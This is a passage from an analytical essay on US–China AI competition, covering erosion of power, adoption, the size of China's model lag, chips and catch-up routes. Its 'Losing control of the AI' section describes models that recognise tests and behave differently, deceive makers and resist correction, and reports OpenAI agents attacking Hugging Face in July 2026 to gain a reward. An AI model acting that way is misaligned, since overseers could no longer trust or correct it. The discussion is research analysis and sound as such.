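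A growth gap of 10 percentage points a year would leave the United States much less time to respond. It needs well over seven years to design and build a new class of missile submarine, and China's economy could double relative to America's before the first one was finished. After about 21 years the ratio would be eight to one, close to the ratio between the American and British economies today. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons and its elections, but it could probably do no more to block China's plans than Britain can do to block America's.

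Fast erosion begins to resemble a decisive advantage because the follower's remedies take longer to work than the gap takes to double, so each is too small by the time it takes effect. China could reach that position without disarming the United States, and there might be no particular day on which Americans lost.

The growth gap might also widen over time. Forethought argues that after AGI a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. For example, if the gap started at 3 log points and doubled every five years, China's economy would be twice the size of America's after about ten years, four times after fourteen and eight times after seventeen. For the first few years, though, the widening gap would be hard to distinguish from a constant one of 3 points, and Washington might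 well plan for a constant gap.

All of these gaps are assumptions. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. A gap of 10 points would astonish them, though it would be modest by Aschenbrenner's standards.

### Reversible and irreversible losses

RAND notes that if AGI spreads as earlier technologies did, rivals can invest, imitate and shift their resources, and the main uncertainty is how quickly they catch up. If AGI doesn't follow that pattern, an early lead could become "an enduring constraint on a rival's ability to compete".

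A country that loses ground gradually can often recover it, if slowly and at some expense. In 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The companies had seven years to do it and complained about the cost, but Britain could still change suppliers. A country that runs its hospitals on a Chinese AI model could similarly switch to an American one when its contract ended, provided a good American one was still available.

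Erosion becomes irreversible when it takes away the means of recovery. If American laboratories lost so many customers that they could no longer pay for new data centres, their models would fall further behind, more customers would leave, and researchers would go where the money was. This is the cycle of partners, markets and talent that Anthropic describes, with China in the lead. A later president who wanted to rebuild the industry would have fewer engineers, allies and factories to do it with.

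Secrecy could have a similar effect. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so rival spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter also expects a country deeper into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. If so, the United States could lose espionage as its cheapest way of catching up. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough to outgrow the world, and one of months might be, unless other countries attacked or imposed a very strict trade embargo. This seems too confident, since the leader would still have to sell products that others could take apart and study.

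The case for gradual erosion depends heavily on the premise that losses are hard to reverse. If a government could reverse them, it could wait for better evidence before acting, and the erosion would be a temporary setback. Otherwise it has a deadline, and it probably won't know when the deadline is.

### Would a country that could win at once hold back?

The erosion argument is weakest if Fearon is wrong and a lead in AI would let China disarm the United States quickly. With the military advantage that Aschenbrenner describes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, Beijing would have no obvious need to spend the next twenty years on trade deals and cheap data centres. The EA Forum post *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* says only that dominance in AI "could (but would not necessarily)" give China such an advantage. Defenders of the erosion argument have several replies.

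One reason to expect gradual erosion is that Beijing could never be sure a disarming strike would work. If its generals thought a strike had a 95% chance of working completely, launching it would mean accepting a one-in-twenty chance that American submarines would destroy Chinese cities. They could avoid that risk by waiting, and if China's economic lead was growing, their position would get stronger every year.

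But this reply works only if the lead lasts. A Chinese government that expected America to catch up within a year would lose its advantage by waiting, and might decide to use it while it could. A short Chinese lead could therefore be more dangerous than a long one if it was large enough to make an attack look feasible, so the idea that leads are brief is less reassuring than some people think.

Another reply appeals to China's character. A commenter on *About the US vs. China argument* observes that China seems less interventionist than the United States and relies more on soft power. The commenter then asks whether this is because Chinese culture is more peaceful or because America is stronger. China has not fought a major war since 1979, but it faced a more powerful United States for all of that time, so we can infer fairly little from its restraint about what it would do with an overwhelming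 advantage.

The best reply is that Beijing could get most of what it wanted without fighting. A leading China could make the offer that Amodei wants democracies to make, sharing the benefits of AI in exchange for political support. Governments that accepted would get cheap medicine, engineering and software, and Beijing would get their votes, their data and access to their ports. It would also keep its trade with the United States. A war would put all of this at risk, so Beijing would have reason to avoid one even if it cared only about its own interests.

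However, it removes much of the difference between the two views. If China could defeat the United States at any time but preferred not to, it would already have a decisive advantage, and Americans would be free only as long as Beijing's preferences stayed the same. The erosion argument is stronger if nuclear deterrence holds, because China would then have no quick victory available.

Gradual erosion also requires the United States not to start a war to stop its own decline. Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", and building data centres or selling software in Africa would look harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that the other side's AI was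 going through an intelligence explosion. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs matter more here than the truth. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a president who thinks China will soon be capable of one might attack first. CNAS wants Washington to run an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

A gap of 3 log points a year would probably never provoke an attack, because no single year's loss would seem worth a nuclear war. A gap of 10 log points a year might provoke one. The faster American power eroded, the less likely it is that the erosion would stay gradual.

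## The case that a Chinese lead is not the main danger

People who fear a Chinese lead, whether they expect sudden defeat or slow decline, assume that the country with the best AI gains power from having it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks power goes to the country that uses a technology most widely, which is often not the one that invented it. Rendall and colleagues think the best AI might end up obeying no country at all. These objections are hard to reconcile, since Ding compares AI to electricity while Rendall and colleagues fear something more like a rival species smarter than humans. But if either is right, the United States could develop the best AI first and still lose the power it was trying to protect.

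### Germany's chemists and America's machine tools

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines how industrial revolutions change which country leads the world economy. In the decades before 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the most productive great power, even though German laboratories led the world in chemistry and German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Many scholars have argued that the country that dominates the most important new industries becomes the leader, but by that account the new leader should have been Germany.

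Ding's explanation is about general-purpose technologies, inventions like electricity that have uses in almost every industry. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users". The potential users of a general-purpose technology are found across nearly the whole economy, so a country gains far more from spreading it than from dominating the industry that makes it.

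American factories used machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal, more widely than factories elsewhere. Good machine tools let a factory make identical parts, and the same skills were used to make rifles, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The United States also trained many ordinary engineers who could install and adapt the machines. Ding calls the schools and training that produced these engineers "skill infrastructure" and thinks it matters more than having the most brilliant scientists. Germany had better chemists, but American companies did more to apply basic chemical processes across many industries.

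He tells a similar story about Japan. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of America's. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, especially its service companies, and Japan fell further behind.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes reviews that question parts of this argument, and a reply by Ding. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people and lost the will to reform, neither of which applies to China. Ding replies that output per head matters as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65% of America's at market exchange rates, is still further behind than Japan's was at its peak. Both explanations fit the Japanese case, and with only three industrial revolutions to study, it is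 hard to show which is right.

In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding called his question a narrow one: if technology drove Britain's rise, how did it make Britain the leader in productivity? His theory therefore bears on the economic part of American power, not on military questions such as whether a Chinese superintelligence could find American submarines.

### Why adoption is slow

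Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They treat improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because adoption depends on how fast people and institutions can change.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as one precedent. Steam-powered factories arranged their machines around a central drive shaft, and owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood wherever the work required. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI slowly too, because they will have to reorganise their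 work and because mistakes there have serious consequences.

An army can be just as slow. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 Asia Society paper, Alvin Graylin says the American military can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. A military that takes a year to approve a model gets little from a laboratory that is six months ahead. But Graylin adds that Chinese government agencies have far shorter testing delays, so Americans should find his example more worrying than reassuring.

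Wei and Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. I think this is the most serious problem for the theory, because in Ding's account countries fell behind because they had too few engineers.

AGI could by definition do an engineer's work, so a country with enough compute could run as many AI engineers as it needed. The country would still have to change its laws, rebuild its factories and win customers' trust, but it would not have to wait a generation to train people. Ding's theory therefore applies much better to AI short of AGI than to AGI itself.

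### Whether either country can break away

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that a lead could produce hegemony only if the leader made a breakthrough it could defend. Drexel thinks this is unlikely for either country because Chinese laboratories are so close behind American ones. Graylin adds that AI has no finish line and that software is almost impossible to keep secret. He cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and benchmarks on which a publicly available OpenAI model matched Mythos at hacking.

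These arguments draw on years when people did most of the research. They are good evidence about what happens to a lead under those conditions, but an intelligence explosion would change the conditions. Drexel wrote in June 2026 that even many optimistic researchers were becoming more sceptical of a sudden take-off. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His report makes Drexel's confidence look premature, though it doesn't prove that this acceleration will go far.

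### If China leads in models, or in adoption

If Ding is right, a Chinese laboratory's building the world's best model would do little by itself to weaken American power, just as Germany's lead in chemistry did little to stop America's rise. American companies might even benefit because, as Graylin points out, Chinese laboratories often release their models openly, which would let American developers build on their advances at little cost. That benefit depends on the laboratories continuing to give their work away. Graylin reports that Alibaba is already debating whether to protect its revenue instead, and a laboratory with a large lead would have more to protect.

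A Chinese lead in adoption would be much worse for the United States. If Chinese factories, hospitals and offices used AI well sooner, Ding's theory predicts that China's productivity would rise faster and that economic leadership would eventually follow. Having the best models would not keep the United States ahead, just as having the best chemists did not make Germany the economic leader. This is the gradual erosion argument with a different cause for the erosion, and chip controls aimed at the best Chinese models would do less to prevent it.

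The theory also implies that Americans might notice a shift in power too late. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, observes that if Ding is right, such shifts begin decades before they become visible, and few politicians plan that far ahead. A president could spend two terms defending America's position at the top of the AI leaderboards while the country was losing the more important contest.

Analysts disagree about who is ahead in adoption. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to win because it has more software engineers spread through its economy and its businesses have adopted digital technology faster. William Matthews, quoted in Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025), thinks China is well placed to deploy new technologies at scale, at home and in poorer countries.

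Graylin agrees with Matthews, but much of his evidence measures popularity. He reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. Neither figure shows whether hospitals treat more patients or factories waste less steel. His figure for industrial robots is better evidence, because robots are closer to the machine tools in Ding's history. China accounts for 54% of the world's new robot installations but only roughly 30% of its manufacturing. This suggests that China may be ahead in factories, even if it trails the United States in offices.

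Drexel thinks American policymakers pay too much attention to breakaway dominance and too little to the values that widely used AI systems carry. Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies are selling cheap models and surveillance systems abroad. He fears these will beat slightly better American products. So a person can reject the claim that a lead would be decisive and still think that Chinese AI threatens freedom in other countries.

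### Losing control of the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the possibility that AI could soon become far more capable than people, but Rendall and colleagues take it seriously and worry that nobody could control such an AI.

Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a developer may not know which goals a system has acquired. Tests do not reliably reveal them, because frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during one. Almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve if it has more resources and is not switched off. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a reason to deceive its makers and resist correction, even if it were not hostile to them.

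A race makes misaligned AI more likely because developers can build AGI faster if they disregard safety. Each side has less time for alignment research, keeps more secrets and finds it harder to work with the other. The least cautious developer may determine the risk for everyone. Rendall and colleagues conclude that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction, whichever country built it.

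The likelihood of losing control of AI is very uncertain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such AI would not necessarily take over. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either way. This evidence justifies precautions, but it does not show that loss of control is more likely than Chinese dominance. The argument relies on loss of control being much worse. It could kill Americans, whereas those living under Chinese hegemony could still hope for a better government later.

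The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the worry less hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on it by OpenAI and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also cite a 2026 incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Breaking rules to earn a reward is very different from trying to seize power. But the attack is a problem for the view that an American lead is a safeguard in itself, because the agents belonged to one of the leading American laboratories.

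### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner replies that fear of losing control is a reason to race. A country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down to work on alignment. A laboratory two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still finish first, but one two months ahead would have to choose between safety and winning. Anthropic's recent delay shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down for safety.

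Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on several doubtful conditions. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

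Racing may also shorten the lead that is supposed to allow time for safety work. If Beijing believes Washington is seeking a decisive advantage, it has more reason to hurry, and perhaps to take hostile action. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warns that China might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. He also recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

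Amodei could reply that a dangerous race can still be worth winning once the other side is running. That depends largely on whether China would slow down if the United States did. If it would, an agreement would protect Americans better than a lead. Otherwise, the more careful country should be ahead, but it is unclear which country that is. Drexel says American companies give much more attention to safety than Chinese ones, while Graylin says China regulates its AI industry more heavily than almost any other country does. Both could be true, since companies can be careful even when their government regulates them lightly.

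Graylin compares the two countries' situation to the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In his version, the United States is pursuing superintelligence alone while China collects the smaller rewards of everyday AI. The comparison fails in an important way, because a country might be able to build superintelligence alone. It works better for safety, where a country gains little from being careful if the other builds something it can't control.

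Even without a treaty, the leader could share what it learns. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Soviet bombs to go off by accident either. The American lead that Aschenbrenner advocates would benefit everyone more if Washington shared its alignment research.

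### Who promoted the race

Commercial interests, as well as argument, helped spread the belief that America must race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied the belief's history in a 2026 paper, "When the Chips Are Down", and found that technology companies had used fear of China to ask for many things, including government contracts, chip controls and lighter regulation. The Transformer article on the race draws on their work.

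In 2017, according to the article, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that the same argument is also used against antitrust and privacy rules.

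Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the fear of a Chinese lead. Anthropic wants export controls on chips so that America wins, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since the same fear can be used to justify whichever policy suits a company, it is reasonable to suspect that some companies chose their policy first.

But Transformer grants that some of the advocates are sincere, and their motives don't settle whether they are right. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union would soon have. Satellite photographs showed that the estimates were badly wrong. The Air Force's motive could not have shown this, because it would have wanted a bigger budget even if the estimates had been right. Similarly, Altman's pitch is not evidence of whether a lead in AI would compound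 or whether American submarines could stay hidden.

Motives matter more when we have to take somebody's word for something. Outsiders can't easily check Amodei's report that AI is speeding up research inside his company, so his stake in the answer is a good reason to want independent evidence. They can check an argument about chip factories or missile defences for themselves. The same standard applies to sceptics such as Graylin, whose 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China do not show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

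## How large leads are and how long they last

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" America's lead in AI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). K3 beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and came third on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best Chinese model on the index with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

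Kimi K3 fell in the rankings even though the model itself had not got worse. American companies released newer models over the summer, and by November Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. A ranking on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last, so it is a poor guide to how far ahead a country is.

### How far behind Chinese models are

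Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a Capabilities Index. It measures the American lead by how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. It has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran DeepSeek's V4 model on nine benchmarks.

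Others compare scores directly, as Stanford University did in its 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised. Bloomberg Intelligence did the same in October using the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (between 4 and 14) |
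| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Best American and Chinese models | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | Best American and Chinese models on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3%, down from 9% in May |

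The percentages are small but hard to interpret. In earlier editions, Stanford took this comparison from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best models have Arena ratings of around 1,500, on a scale with no natural zero. A 2.7% gap at that level is about 40 points, which means the better model wins about 56% of the votes. People asking everyday questions may barely notice the difference between two models even if only one of them can break into a well-defended network.

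In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that technological advantages "evaporate in months". But Stanford's newer figure is slightly above two percent, and on Epoch's index the gap never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025. American laboratories kept advancing while Chinese ones caught up with their earlier work.

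The estimates in months differ partly because analysts disagree about what counts as catching up. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The same data also give a lag of about seven months, because the average gap in that period was 8 points and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

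In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to measure the gap by fitting a trend line to each country's models and comparing the lines, rather than by matching individual models. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Matching it to the weaker American model overstates the gap, and matching it to the stronger one understates it.

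Estimates of the lead also depend on the choice of tests. Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private ones. CAISI used two benchmarks whose questions developers had not seen, which may be one reason its estimate of the lead is high. Comparisons of public models also miss part of the lead, because American companies hold back some of their best models. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

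A country can also be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. In the month when K3 topped the coding test, British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A separate British estimate that July put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Cyber tests matter more than website design tests for anyone worried about a sudden attack.

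JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) finds the gap between the US and China narrower than benchmarks suggest, but it counts the price and market share of Chinese models as well as their ability. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks many Americans don't distinguish between these measures and so keep believing that China is about to win, although evaluations have consistently put it behind. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

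The best estimate is that Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones in the autumn of 2026, about the average gap since 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could reach nine months if American companies stop distillation.

### Chips and money

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in models. Huawei will produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, according to an estimate cited by Anthropic. In a study Anthropic also cites, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Chinese chip factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Chinese factories also struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

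Chinese laboratories have made up some of the shortage with American chips. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This could be legal, because the export rules covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the rules to such use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

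Washington has loosened some controls on China's access to computing power and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and at first held up the purchases, so the number of H200s that reach Chinese laboratories depends on Beijing as well as Washington. By November 2026 the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed its releases as a result, and that data centres in the region had idle chips.

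DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but it is unclear how far the move has gone. JPMorganChase says DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on them. Anthropic cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. DeepSeek might have used both, and it has an obvious reason not to disclose any use of banned chips.

America also has far more money. Stanford counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI. JPMorganChase estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, but this measures something different, so the two figures should not be added together. Private investment figures also leave out the tens of billions of dollars of public money that Beijing has spent on AI and chips. Chinese companies have less to reinvest because of a price war, which Bloomberg Intelligence thinks could keep their industry unprofitable until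 2030.

The United States' very large advantage in chips and money has produced a lead of only about seven months, mainly because following costs much less than leading.

### How followers catch up

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used roughly a sixth as much computing power as the original GPT-4, which it outscored. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored just below GPT-5, which was less than six months old, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the computing power. OpenAI has not published its figure, so Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Still, if the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls this quickly, a country with few chips can remain competitive by waiting a few months.

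Part of the saving comes from published research, because laboratories describe new training methods in papers and others copy them. Even when a laboratory keeps its method secret, rivals learn from the result that it can be done. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the details secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published an account of its training methods.

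When one Chinese laboratory releases the weights of a strong model, the others can study, run and build on it without paying for the original training.

Distillation works on closed models too. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's cybersecurity agency also said Chinese developers had extracted abilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. It probably explains some of it, though a laboratory still needs good engineers and plenty of chips to use the answers well.

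A spy could wipe out a lead in a day by stealing a model's weights, though the thief would still have to build the next model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out the best-funded state hackers. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three.

Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. An engineer who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of repeating them. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this continued movement of staff, along with open weights and limited government funding, as a sign that the United States and China are not yet in an all-out race to AGI.

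These routes bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, as in ChinaTalk's comparison with cyclists. This is why China can stay seven months behind for years.

### What could stop them

American companies have begun to guard their models more closely. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and laboratories now hide much of the reasoning their models write before answering, which is the most useful part to copy. A company could go further and keep its best model for its own researchers, so that nobody outside could distil it, but it would then earn nothing from selling that model. More companies might give up that revenue as AI becomes more valuable for research.

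A shortage of chips takes longer to hold a follower back. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power has enough to repeat experiments whose results it already knows. It would have much more trouble if the leader stopped publishing, because it would then have to run the failed experiments too.

Automated research would make both problems worse for the follower. Automated researchers do not change employers or give talks at conferences, and a laboratory's chips limit how many it can run. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute therefore turns into a lead in methods, which makes each chip more productive, and then into a lasting lead in AI. A ten-to-one advantage in chips does not give a ten-to-one advantage in researchers today, because China has many talented people, but it could if research were automated.

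But automated researchers could also work for the follower. They could test thousands of guesses about how the leader's model works, or look for holes in the leader's security. Miles Brundage and a co-author, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, also point out that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If each further step takes more of both than the last, the leader slows down while the follower is still taking the easier steps. Better training methods might avoid these diminishing returns, but nobody knows for how long. Anthropic's argument is plausible for a period when AI does most of the research, but weaker for the present, when the compute gap has widened and the model gap has stayed about the same.

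### What China would need to take the lead

Suppose China is 8 points behind on Epoch's index and the American frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. To catch up in two years, China's score would have to rise by 18 points a year, almost 30% faster than the leader's, even as China got closer and had less to copy. Chinese laboratories did close the gap this fast for a time after May 2024, when they were 14 months behind, but they were learning things that American laboratories had known for a year.

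More chips would help China most. Chinese manufacturers could supply them if they learned to make advanced memory and to produce chips without ASML's best machines, or the US government could allow large sales of H200s and their successors. Neither source would be enough on its own for long, because American companies would keep buying chips too.

A better method could let a Chinese laboratory close the gap with fewer chips. The best scores on Epoch's index rose more slowly before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Since then, reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have improved by only 6. A Chinese laboratory that found an advance of the same size and kept it to itself for a year would gain about 8 points, which is the whole of the present gap. It would have to stop publishing its methods and weights to keep that gain. Anthropic says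 Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models private.

China could also take the lead if American AI development stopped. A serious accident might lead to a long pause, or investors might decide that AI was a bubble, a fear that JPMorganChase mentions. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the new chips for American data centres, though existing chips would keep working. A seven-month pause would not quite let China catch up, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

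A Chinese lead in the next few years would most likely be narrow, and probably brief, unless AI-driven research let it grow.

### What four months could be worth

METR measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead has AI that can do tasks twice as long as the follower's can, such as two days' work on its own instead of one. That advantage is useful to a company but would not let one country dominate another.

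If the leader's AI starts making research ten times faster once it can do tasks that take a person one week, ten doublings of task length fit into the next four months. That multiplies task length by about a thousand, so the leader's AI can then do tasks that would take a person about twenty years, while the follower's AI has only just reached one-week tasks.

The follower may now speed up in the same way. If it does, and the leader keeps going at the same pace, the leader stays ahead by a factor of about a thousand. If the leader runs out of easy improvements after ten doublings, the follower catches up in another four months. Even then, the leader would be ahead by a factor of at least 32 between the second month and the sixth. If the follower has fewer chips and can speed up only fivefold, the gap grows by a factor of 32 every four months for as long as the leader keeps going.

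A lot depends on what the leader can do before the follower speeds up. It could search the follower's software for weaknesses and perhaps sabotage the follower's research, since both can mostly be done on a computer. But the length of the tasks an AI can do doesn't measure its owner's power. An AI that can do twenty years of engineering on its own does not give its owner a thousand times as many ships, and construction may still be held up for three months by a steel delivery.

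Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2019 essay "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" that one project could come to dominate the world even if AI progress were gradual. Many people thought this would require a sudden jump, since gradual progress would leave others close behind. Kokotajlo supposed that progress might resemble the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. In the industrial era, a country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have beaten them all. At the faster speeds, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are quite ordinary between competing laboratories.

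Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a leader may need to be many steps ahead. If AI ability came in numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but gain no decisive advantage over one at level 29. They doubt any country could get fifteen levels ahead while its rivals can steal its models or attack its data centres. They also think a very rapid intelligence explosion would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

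Kokotajlo could accept all of this about levels, since fifteen levels might take ten years at today's pace but only a few months in an intelligence explosion. His argument depends on the follower's delay staying at a few months while everything else speeds up, and this is its weakest part. (He later wrote that one of the essay's key arguments was flawed.) Some delays would shrink, and copying a method might take only days if AI can do the work. Other delays would not, because a data centre takes a year or more to build and better research can't get a follower round an export ban overnight. A leader is therefore more likely to pull away if its advantage is in chips rather than ideas, which favours the United States.

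### Whether AI research is speeding up

The public data show no sign of the tenfold speedup in research that the example assumed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. The score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which is close to the usual rate. If AI were already making research ten times faster, the score might be rising by something like 140 points a year, and American laboratories would cover the present gap with China in three weeks.

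A smaller effect could be hard to see. Companies have spent more on chips every year, and a steady rise in scores could mean that research is getting harder and help from AI is offsetting the added difficulty. The index also covers only models with enough public test results, so a laboratory could be progressing faster internally than in its public releases.

Amodei says that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so scores from before then cannot refute his claim. The large American lead on the Artificial Analysis index in November is consistent with it, but tighter rules on renting chips, new defences against distillation or changes to the index's tests could also explain that lead.

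Even if scores clearly started rising faster, that would not prove that AI was doing the research. Progress also sped up in 2024, because people had found a better way to train models. Outsiders would learn more if a laboratory gave two teams the same research problems and the same number of chips, let only one use its best AI, and published how long each took.

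## Whether an economic lead can become permanent

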